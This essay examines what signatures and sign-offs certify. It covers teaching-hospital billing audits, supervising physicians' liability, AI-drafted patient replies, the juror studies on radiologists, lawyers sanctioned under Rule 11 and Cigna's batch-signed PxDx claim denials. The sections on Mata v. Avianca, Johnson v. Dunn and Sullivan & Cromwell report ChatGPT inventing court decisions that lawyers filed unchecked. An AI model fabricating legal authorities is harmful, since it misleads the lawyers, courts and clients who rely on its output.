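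The presence rule probably helps catch some errors too. A surgeon at the operating table can see the patient as well as hear the resident's account, and can take over. However, Medicare pays the same fee for the physician's involvement whether or not the physician catches an error.

Medicare applies a similar principle when a physician shares a hospital visit with a PA or nurse practitioner. It generally pays whichever of them spent more than half of the total visit time or performed a substantive part of the medical decision-making. That person must sign and date the record, so here the signer is supposed to be the person who did that work.

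### The audits of teaching hospitals

Medicare had required physicians' personal involvement since the 1960s but enforced the requirement inconsistently. GAO found that the physician's presence was not adequately documented in 67% of the teaching physicians' claims it reviewed in 1971 and 49% of those it reviewed in 1986. The insurers that processed Medicare's claims applied different standards, and the one serving Dartmouth's medical centre accepted countersignatures as proof until 1993. In a 1994 internal memo, Medicare described the main instructions as "admittedly ambiguous" and conceded that nobody had enforced them vigorously.

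Federal auditors then examined the University of Pennsylvania's physician practices. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Status Report--Office of Inspector General/Department of Justice Joint Project*, a significant number of bills lacked documentation that the teaching physician had been present. In December 1995 the university agreed to pay about $30 million, without admitting wrongdoing. That same month Medicare finally issued a clear national rule on the teaching physician's presence.

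The Inspector General and the Justice Department extended the audit to other institutions under the name Physicians at Teaching Hospitals (PATH). Thomas Jefferson University settled for $12 million in 1996, the University of Virginia for $8.6 million in 1997 and the University of Pittsburgh for $17 million in 1998. *Georgetown settles PATH lawsuit for $5.3 million* reports a fifth settlement. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Johns Hopkins University Will Pay $800,000 To Resolve Medicare Fraud Case* (2003) reports a late settlement over bills from 1994. The six settlements total $73.7 million.

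The PATH auditors reviewed random samples of hospital admissions. They accepted a physician's countersignature only if something else in the record showed that the physician had been with the patient. A countersignature alone could mean that the physician had been there, or only that the physician had read the resident's note later as part of ordinary teaching.

The settlement sums are a poor guide to how many physicians were absent. Some physicians were surely present and failed to write it down. The auditors also looked for "upcoding", billing for a more complex service than the patient received. In the Pennsylvania and Jefferson negotiations, the Justice Department extrapolated from one year of inpatient services to several years of all physician billing. Both universities told GAO that the threat of False Claims Act penalties influenced their decision to settle.

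Two audits, at Yale and Dartmouth, found no significant errors. The auditors spent ten months on Dartmouth and found $778 in overpayments, which they decided not to collect. Dartmouth estimated its own costs at about $1.7 million, a large sum for confirming that signatures were mostly sound. GAO suggested concentrating audits on institutions with signs of trouble.

The auditors checked whether Medicare owed the money. They did not compare how patients fared with and without a physician in the room, so the audits cannot be used to work out how often physicians caught errors.

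### Whether a supervisor owes the patient a duty

A patient who sues a physician for malpractice must show that the physician owed them a duty of care, which normally comes from a physician–patient relationship. A supervisor who never met the patient can argue that no such relationship existed. Two state supreme courts rejected this argument as a complete defence, in cases that did not involve a co-signature.

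On the evening of 5 December 1984, Richard Kazior was at home, on call to supervise obstetrics residents at a North Carolina hospital two miles away. A resident phoned to say that a baby's shoulder had become stuck during delivery. Kazior left at once, but the delivery was over when he arrived. The family alleged that the child suffered severe and permanent injuries. Their expert said that Kazior should have phoned at the start of his shift to ask about the patients, because the mother's diabetes and extreme obesity made this complication a known risk.

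Justice Mitchell (1992), in *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hosp., Inc*, held that Kazior owed the child reasonable care in supervising the residents. Kazior had formally accepted that responsibility and knew that the residents were treating patients. Heads of department at three other teaching hospitals had stated that supervisors could wait at home for a call unless someone specifically anticipated a problem.

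The Ohio case concerned a supervisor who had even less contact with the patient. In January 1995 a physician at Akron City Hospital ordered that Cathy Lownsbury's labour be induced. The residents gave her another test instead and sent her home. The test allegedly ran for two hours and twenty minutes and suggested fetal distress, but only eighteen minutes of the tracing were reviewed. Four days later her daughter was born with severe brain damage. Thomas Stover, the supervising obstetrician that day, had never seen Lownsbury and didn't know she was in the hospital.

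Justice Resnick (2002), writing for the Supreme Court of Ohio in *Lownsbury v. VanBuren*, held that a physician who takes on the supervision of residents can have a physician-patient relationship with a patient he has had no direct or indirect contact with. An earlier Ohio test had required active participation in the patient's care. Resnick rejected it because a supervisor could then escape the duty to supervise by providing no supervision. This seems right to the extent that the physician agreed to supervise actively. Stover, the defendant physician, argued that he had agreed only to be available if a resident asked for help, and the court left that question for a jury.

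Neither court found the supervisor negligent, and a resident's mistake alone would not have made him so. Resnick cited a Michigan case in which supervisors were liable for their own failure to supervise adequately. Gillum's seal, by contrast, made him answerable for Duncan's mistakes as well as his own.

### What the signature adds

Even if the duty comes from agreeing to supervise, a co-signature can matter a great deal, as it did for Robert Ochoa, an emergency physician in El Paso. In January 2016 a PA treated Leticia Avila for a bruised knee after a fall and discharged her at 12:45 a.m. About an hour later Ochoa co-signed the chart beside a template sentence: "I agree with the assessment and care plan, and confirm the diagnosis(es)." The day after her visit Avila had a stroke that left her permanently incapacitated. Her guardian alleged that she had been sent home with serious neurological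 symptoms that needed immediate treatment.

In *Robert R. Ochoa, M.D. v. Elvira Avila* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2024), Ochoa said that he had never been at Avila's bedside and that the PA had not consulted him. He wasn't the PA's registered supervisor either, but understood that hospital policy required him to co-sign. He also argued that the hospital might have needed these attestations to bill. The judges took the template's words "to mean what they say" and held that confirming a diagnosis after reading a chart was a medical decision, even though the patient had already left. This gave the guardian enough evidence of a physician–patient relationship to continue the lawsuit. The court did not decide whether Ochoa had been careless.

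In *Almonte v Shaukat*, New York's Appellate Division was less willing to say what a co-signature means. A PA had examined a woman with a painful breast lump and sent the chart to the attending physician for co-signature the next day. Thirteen months after the visit, tests confirmed she had stage III breast cancer. The physician's expert called co-signing "a customary administrative function", while the patient's expert said physicians must review the PA's work and not simply rubber-stamp it. In 2022 the court held that this disagreement needed a trial.

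A supervising physician's liability for the care given by a physician assistant (PA) varies by state. In *Ellis v Mollette* (2024), New York's Appellate Division confirmed that a physician who inadequately supervises a PA can be liable for malpractice. Under Texas regulations, the registered supervising physician retains legal responsibility for a PA's care. But JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, describes a Georgia decision that found a supervising physician not liable for a PA's negligence.

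In an Ohio case described in Horty Springer's *Kaiser v. Ohio State Univ*, the court held that an attending physician who had signed the record of a patient with an undiagnosed ruptured appendix was immune from personal liability. He had seen the patient for four minutes, discussed the case with a resident and reviewed the chart. The court found that he had remained a supervisor and had not taken on the patient as his own.

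Physicians who must sign charts for patients they had no chance to see can change what they sign. Kusterbeck passes on this suggested wording: "Chart reviewed and signed as required. I did not see the patient." The note resembles the written disclaimer that Gillum could have attached to his drawings. It is more honest than a template confirming a diagnosis, and it may well give the physician a better defence, but it helps the patient only if someone reads the chart properly.

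### What a co-signer can catch

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether requiring physicians to co-sign charts improves care. By JUCM's count, 27 states have ended supervision requirements for all or most nurse practitioners, including Kansas and New York in 2022 and Utah in 2023. It would be hard to isolate the effect of the signature by comparing patients before and after such a law, because ending supervision changes much more than who signs the chart, and hospitals can still require co-signatures under their own policies.

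The lawsuits do give some idea of what a co-signer can notice. When the PA hadn't consulted him, Ochoa relied on the PA's chart and looked further only if something in it raised a concern. This is a reasonable way to find an odd prescription or a plan that doesn't fit the diagnosis, but a bad way to find a symptom the PA overlooked, because the PA is unlikely to have written it down.

In the New York case, the chart may have made the care look better than it was. It recorded advice to get an ultrasound and a mammogram. The discharge form the hospital produced mentioned a cyst and gave the location of a breast clinic, but did not include that plan. Someone reading only the treatment plan in the chart would have had little reason to telephone the patient, but comparing it with the discharge form could have revealed the discrepancy.

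A late review can still be useful if the harm develops slowly. A physician who noticed the missing instructions the next day could have called the woman back months before her diagnosis. But with a stroke, even an hour may matter. Ochoa testified that time was "of the essence" and that he would expect a PA who suspected a stroke to consult him immediately.

Some supervising physicians review only a sample of charts. In *John Collip, M.D. v. Vickie Ratts* (Baker, 2015), an Indiana court considered an agreement requiring a physician to review at least 5% of a nurse practitioner's charts each week. The physician failed to do so, and a patient to whom the nurse practitioner had prescribed several medications died. The court concluded that the physician owed the nurse practitioner's patients a duty, according to DePaul University's *Indiana Court Rules Physicians Must Fulfill Collaborative Practice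 Agreement Obligations*. The same court had earlier found no duty in a case involving another 5% agreement, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA affirms ruling clearing consulting doctor in death case claiming negligence*.

Even a reviewer who misses nothing will catch, on average, only 5% of isolated errors by checking a random 5% of charts. Repeated errors are much easier to find this way. If a nurse practitioner makes the same prescribing mistake with 30 patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those patients' charts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The review might come too late for some of them, but it could protect later patients.

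### Replies drafted by AI

Physicians now also approve text drafted by language models, not just by colleagues. Some hospital systems use a model to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. When a clinician must approve the draft before it goes out, that approval is a sign-off in the strict sense, unlike much co-signing in emergency departments.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real patients, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing before sending. The drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

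Heavy editing is mildly reassuring, since a clinician who rewrites a draft has presumably read it, but it doesn't measure the share of errors clinicians catch. A physician can shorten a reply and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. To measure that share, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know.

A reviewer may also have fewer reasons to be suspicious of a well-written draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies, half by doctors and half by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy. The participants correctly identified the source of 73% of the AI's replies, but only 50% of the doctors'.

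Some errors are hard to see in the draft. Another study in that review, by Tse and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy was writing, the model recognised this 76% of the time. A reply can be medically sound but addressed to the wrong person, so a reviewer might need to reread the original message to notice the mistake. The model disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. Both studies used models that are now old, so these error rates probably don't describe current systems.

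### How jurors judge radiologists who use AI

A further problem for a radiologist who signs a report after an AI has read the same scan is that the AI's answer may become evidence. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this might affect a malpractice case by asking US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises the experiment, and AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the sample as 1,334 people. Participants read about either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer, in one of five versions that varied whether an AI had also read the scan and whether it agreed with the radiologist.

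According to AZmed, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. Participants were harsher than when no AI was involved, although the radiologist had made the same mistake. They were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the abnormality too. But AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that showing participants the AI's error rates reduced the extra blame for disagreeing with it.

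The error rates are relevant because jurors who don't know how often the AI raises false alarms may think that ignoring it was obviously careless. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who overrides one of them will usually be right, but only the mistaken overrides are likely to end in a lawsuit about a missed disease.

This could push radiologists to defer to the AI, making their review less independent, since they get more blame for wrongly overriding it than for sharing its mistake. The experiment did not test whether radiologists behave this way. It also covered only missed disease, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a procedure.

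A 2026 follow-up, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, tested whether a more careful procedure would help. It randomly divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. Both considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, causing irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice.

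The second review did not help the hypothetical patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. It still reduced perceived liability by about 22 percentage points, perhaps because it made the radiologist look more diligent. A hospital might reasonably adopt double review to reduce perceived liability alone, but it would need a different study to learn whether its radiologists found more bleeds. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and that it is unknown whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

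## The lawyer's signature on court filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper filed for a client in a US federal court, and the court must strike a paper that stays unsigned. Unlike a teaching physician, the lawyer doesn't have to write out what they checked, because the rule defines what the signature certifies. In the version that took effect in 1983, it certified that the signer had read the paper and believed, after "reasonable inquiry", that it had a basis in fact and in law.

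According to *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985), the jurist Joseph Story already thought in the nineteenth century that a lawyer's signature certified the substance of a document as well as its form. But Rule 11 at first required only sincere belief, which a lawyer could have without checking anything. The committee in charge of the rule decided that this was not working, and since 1983 courts have asked whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who signs without making one breaks the rule, a failure similar to Gillum's when he sealed a drawing he had not reviewed.

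### Punishing the signer or the firm

The 1983 rule required courts to sanction "the person who signed" an improper paper, the client, or both, but it did not mention law firms. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this omission in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had signed papers accusing Marvel and others of forging his client's signature, an accusation the trial judge found baseless and poorly investigated. The judge imposed a $100,000 sanction and split it between LeFlore and the partnership he had formed with Radovan Pavelic partway through the case.

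The Supreme Court held that only LeFlore could be sanctioned. Justice Scalia relied mainly on the text of the rule, which required an individual's signature, so "the person who signed" had to be that individual. He also called the signer's duty nondelegable. Partners are normally liable for one another's authorised acts, but a lawyer who signs under Rule 11 represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment", and he can't leave that to a trusted subordinate.

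The lower court had argued that making firms pay would encourage them to monitor their lawyers. Scalia doubted that this would achieve more than penalizing only the signer, who would know that the firm would not share the penalty. He conceded that a firm usually has more money to reimburse the other side, but said the rule's purpose was to punish. Justice Marshall, dissenting alone, thought judges should be free to choose whom to penalize. He argued that a lawyer might take more care if a mistake could cost both the lawyer and the firm.

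Each side described a real incentive. Suppose an unchecked filing carries a 1% risk of a $10,000 sanction. If only the signer pays, skipping the check costs the signer $100 on average, so the signer has reason to spend some time on it, but the firm has no reason under the rule to spend anything. If the firm pays, and makes 1,000 such filings a year, it faces $100,000 in expected sanctions and could sensibly hire someone to check them all. But an associate whose firm always pays risks only their reputation and job.

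In 1993, the rule's drafters extended liability beyond the lawyer who signs. A firm now "must be held jointly responsible" for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, which goes further than the discretion Marshall wanted. Courts can also sanction any lawyer responsible for a violation, including one who did not sign. Under the current text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lawyers make the certification by "signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating" a paper, so they risk sanctions if they keep advocating a claim after learning that it is false.

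### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed the case in a New York state court, but Avianca had it moved to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted to practise. Peter LoDuca, a colleague who was admitted there, became the lawyer of record, while Schwartz kept doing all the legal work.

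Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz researched the reply with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions supporting Mata's position. LoDuca signed the reply under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he testified that when he read it he was "basically looking for a flow" and for any large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cases it cited or ask Schwartz how he had found them, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

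LoDuca's signature met the requirement that an admitted lawyer sign the reply, which could not have been filed without it. He had the training, the time and the power to refuse, but he caught none of the invented cases before signing. He then missed two more chances to catch them. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, but LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, Schwartz prepared an affidavit with excerpts from ChatGPT attached, brought it to him, and watched him look it over and sign. Castel called the legal analysis in one of the supposed decisions "gibberish"; the decision began as a claim over a man's death and then turned into a different man's complaint about missing a flight to New York.

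The signature worked as a way of holding liability. Castel fined LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Under Scalia's 1989 reading, Rule 11 would have allowed sanctions against LoDuca but not against Schwartz, who did the research, or the firm. The firm was partly responsible because it had no account with either of the main legal databases, and the cheaper service it used gave Schwartz limited access to federal cases, which is why he tried ChatGPT. The firm afterward expanded its subscription and arranged training, which it would have had less reason to do under the 1989 reading.

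Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only for bad faith. He wrote that an inadequate inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. This makes an empty review easier to punish than a poor one, and it could tempt a signer to look up one or two cases mainly to protect themselves.

### Johnson v. Dunn

Two years later, lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, repeated much of this despite having far better resources. They were defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) recounts that William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford checked the additions for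 grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. Five citations were false. The head of the practice group, William Lunsford, was also named on both motions. He hadn't reviewed one, and had approved the other about fifteen minutes after receiving it.

Lunsford explained that his group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. Like the Hyatt engineers and their steel fabricator, Cranford and Lunsford assumed that someone else had done the work. Rule 11 normally makes the signer responsible for checking.

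The custom had probably seemed safe. After the incident, the firm paid 28 lawyers from another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's filings, and they found no other fabrications. A lawyer who trusted colleagues' citations without checking them would almost always have been right, and people become complacent about reliable colleagues just as they do about reliable machines.

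Judge Anna Manasco could not use Rule 11, because since 1993 it has not covered motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. She considered this gap unintended and relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that all three lawyers met that standard but the firm did not, because it had warned its lawyers about invented citations since June 2023 and required written permission to use ChatGPT for research. Under Rule 11, the firm would have been jointly responsible unless it could show exceptional circumstances. Because the rule exempts discovery motions, the result was the same as in *Pavelic*, with the individuals punished and the firm released.

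Manasco thought the usual penalties were too weak. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She removed the three lawyers from the case, referred them to the licensing authorities, and ordered them to send her decision to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in every other case they were handling.

*Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025), by a retired judge and a law professor, questions whether such harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal. Butler Snow had similarly pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "pure luck" and refused to give credit for it, because a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions to skip the check. This seems right as a matter of deterrence. The citations had also taken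 up the court's and the other side's time, whether or not the legal points were correct.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Nine months after Manasco's order, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, made the same kind of mistake. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of the Prince group. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the motion contained invented and misquoted authorities. There were dozens of corrections. The firm already told lawyers in mandatory training to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check AI output independently. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who apologised to the judge, wrote that the lawyers had not followed these rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also failed.

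Opposing lawyers flagged the errors, as they had in *Mata* and *Johnson*. They have the independence that a colleague lacks, and their clients pay them to find faults. They still miss some bad citations, which then go unreported.

### Whether heavier sanctions have worked

Some courts now impose heavier penalties. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The European human rights court banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of citation mistakes, as So reported in November 2026 in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

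Courts are less consistent about signers who did not do the research. Manasco's order cites a Wyoming case in which the judge sanctioned lawyers who had let a colleague sign for them on a motion they never saw. But in a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules and sanctioned only two. The third was local counsel, a role similar to LoDuca's, and had said he received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. If late delivery is an excuse, local counsel have less reason to insist on seeing a brief early.

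The best-known count of the problem comes from Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who started a public database of court decisions in April 2025. It listed 234 cases worldwide when EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) covered Manasco's order that July. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Failed deterrence is one of several things that could have produced this tenfold rise in sixteen months.

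Roughly speaking, the number of recorded cases is:

filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation × share that a court notices and writes about

If three times as many filings used AI and courts became twice as likely to notice the fakes, recorded cases would rise sixfold with no change in how carefully lawyers checked. Charlotin also had to find old cases after starting the database, which would have made the early growth look steeper. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

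More recent figures show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may disappear as late entries arrive. Vaquill (2026), a company blog, recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October, so Charlotin added 150 cases in the following six weeks. Only 117 are listed for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier quarters if the quarterly figures were as current as the total. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern, so a lawyer who became more careful in September might not affect the count until winter.

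The total also includes people who represent themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), found that they accounted for most of the US cases. They make the same certification under Rule 11 when they sign, but professional discipline cannot reach them because they have no licence to lose. Comparing them with lawyers may therefore be a better test of the sanctions. If fear of discipline is reducing fake citations, cases involving lawyers should fall faster. If better models are responsible, cases in both groups should fall. A researcher could also count the fakes nobody had noticed by checking every citation, as Butler Snow's auditors did for one group of lawyers, in random samples of filings from before and after a court toughened its penalties.

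The evidence doesn't yet show that heavier sanctions have reduced the problem. Better models explain the decline more convincingly, because they would help everyone who uses them, including people who don't know about *Johnson v. Dunn*.

### Certificates and citation checks

Some judges responded by requiring lawyers to sign an additional document. In 2023, while LoDuca and Schwartz were awaiting their hearing, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring all lawyers to file certificates about their use of generative AI, according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). Such a certificate was probably of some use as a warning, since Schwartz had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" and a form about its risks might have corrected him. But Reeves had received repeated warnings by 2025 and still used ChatGPT.

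A certificate also depends on what the signer knows. Cranford did not know that his supervisor's citations came from ChatGPT, so he could have certified in good faith that the motions contained nothing written by AI. A false certificate may make a lawyer easier to punish, but Rule 11 already makes the signer responsible for not checking.

In a mechanical check, a clerk or a program looks up each citation to see whether the named case is there. No one needs to know where the citation came from. In *Mata*, the citation for the main case ChatGPT invented led to an unrelated case, which free websites would have shown. In *Johnson*, at least four of the five false citations would have failed the check because they led to a different case or to nothing. The fifth used the name and docket number of a real case, so a crude check might have passed it.

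The work is not heavy. Butler Snow's 330 audited filings contained about seven citations each. At two minutes per lookup, that is roughly a quarter of an hour per filing, and software could do it faster. Charlotin himself offers an automated checker, Pelaikan, with a free tier and paid plans, as *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes. (He therefore has a commercial interest in the tools that he partly credits for the decline.)

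A failed citation check also has to be able to stop the filing. Schwartz searched for one of the cases ChatGPT gave him, couldn't find it, and still submitted it without telling the court. It would be safer for someone else to run the check, or for the court's electronic filing system to hold any paper with a citation that doesn't match a known case until the lawyer explains it. Courts already strike unsigned papers, and an unmatched citation is nearly as easy to detect as a missing signature. Some holds would be false alarms, since databases don't contain every unpublished decision.

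Even a perfect citation lookup would miss a lawyer's false description of a real case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases, which someone could have caught only by reading the decisions.

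## Signatures produced in volume: insurance denials and foreclosure affidavits

LoDuca had time to look up the cases in the brief he signed. Other signers approve more documents than they could read. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay in this way, and employees at several US mortgage companies signed sworn statements used to foreclose on homes. In both businesses, the law required a person's signature before the company could act, and the company arranged the work so that hardly anyone read what they signed.

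### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary" in a letter signed by one of its medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

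Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Usually a nurse screens the claim and then a medical director examines it. Former insurance executives said this process can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test costs the insurer less than reviewing the claim.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", removed most of that cost. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as justifying certain tests and procedures. After treatment, the provider bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software compares the pair with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors approved them in batches with an electronic signature, without seeing any patient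 records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

An earlier decision shows why nobody wanted the doctors to take longer. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its officials estimated that doing so would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying without review. They expected this to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so it made more financial sense for Cigna either to pay them all or to deny them without a proper review.

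### Nine and a half seconds

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. A real review might take five minutes, long enough to open the patient's record, find out why the doctor ordered the test and compare that with Cigna's policy. At that rate, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the case against the reviews doesn't depend on it. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a company spreadsheet that ProPublica obtained. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds. A director who did nothing else in that time would have had about 9.5 seconds for each claim. At five minutes apiece, the same director could have reviewed about 3,800 claims, or 3% of them, leaving no time for the rest. (Former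 Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's figures were total denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.)

The same calculation works for any signer whose output is known. Dividing the person's working time by the number of items signed gives the longest average time they could have spent on each. If that is less than the minimum time needed to find a mistake, most of the reviews could not have found one, whatever the signer remembers. A longer average proves much less, since LoDuca would have passed this test easily.

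Cigna replied that a doctor had little to examine. It said in a public statement that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Patients have already had the treatment when a claim is denied, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill them for it. A provider who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim with the right one.

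A doctor who knows the policy could reasonably decide 50 claims together if they all involve the same test and the same unacceptable diagnosis. But the software has already compared the codes, and it does that better than a doctor. The remaining errors are mostly wrong codes and patients whose circumstances the list doesn't cover, and a doctor needs the patient's record to find them. If the task is as Cigna describes it, the doctor's signature seems to add almost nothing to the software's check.

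Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If one denial in ten was wrong, Cigna wrongly denied 30,000 claims in those two months and, at a 5% appeal rate, would have reviewed only 1,500 of them again. Nobody outside Cigna knows the real error rate, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, maintained that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

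### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Many had employer insurance, which the federal law ERISA regulates, and their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of the plan, which would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

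Drozd was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He ruled that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on their insurance claims, and they had no evidence that it had. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. The main surviving claim was that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plan. A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived for two plaintiffs.

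In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a filing by both sides' lawyers, Cigna said in its defence that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A director who knows the policy by heart might do that in nine seconds, but could hardly keep up that pace for 121,000 denials in a row.

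The case has not reached trial. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone in the same position. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

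### California's SB 1120

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added rules for insurers that use software to help with these decisions. According to the law firm Proskauer, the bill took effect on 1 January 2025.

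Under the bill, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The licensed professional must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the individual clinical circumstances. Cigna's process, as ProPublica described it, would probably fail this standard, because a director can learn very little about a patient's circumstances from codes and a coverage policy. The bill also covers any "other software tool", so it would not help to classify PxDx as software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", as Cigna (2023) did in a later statement.

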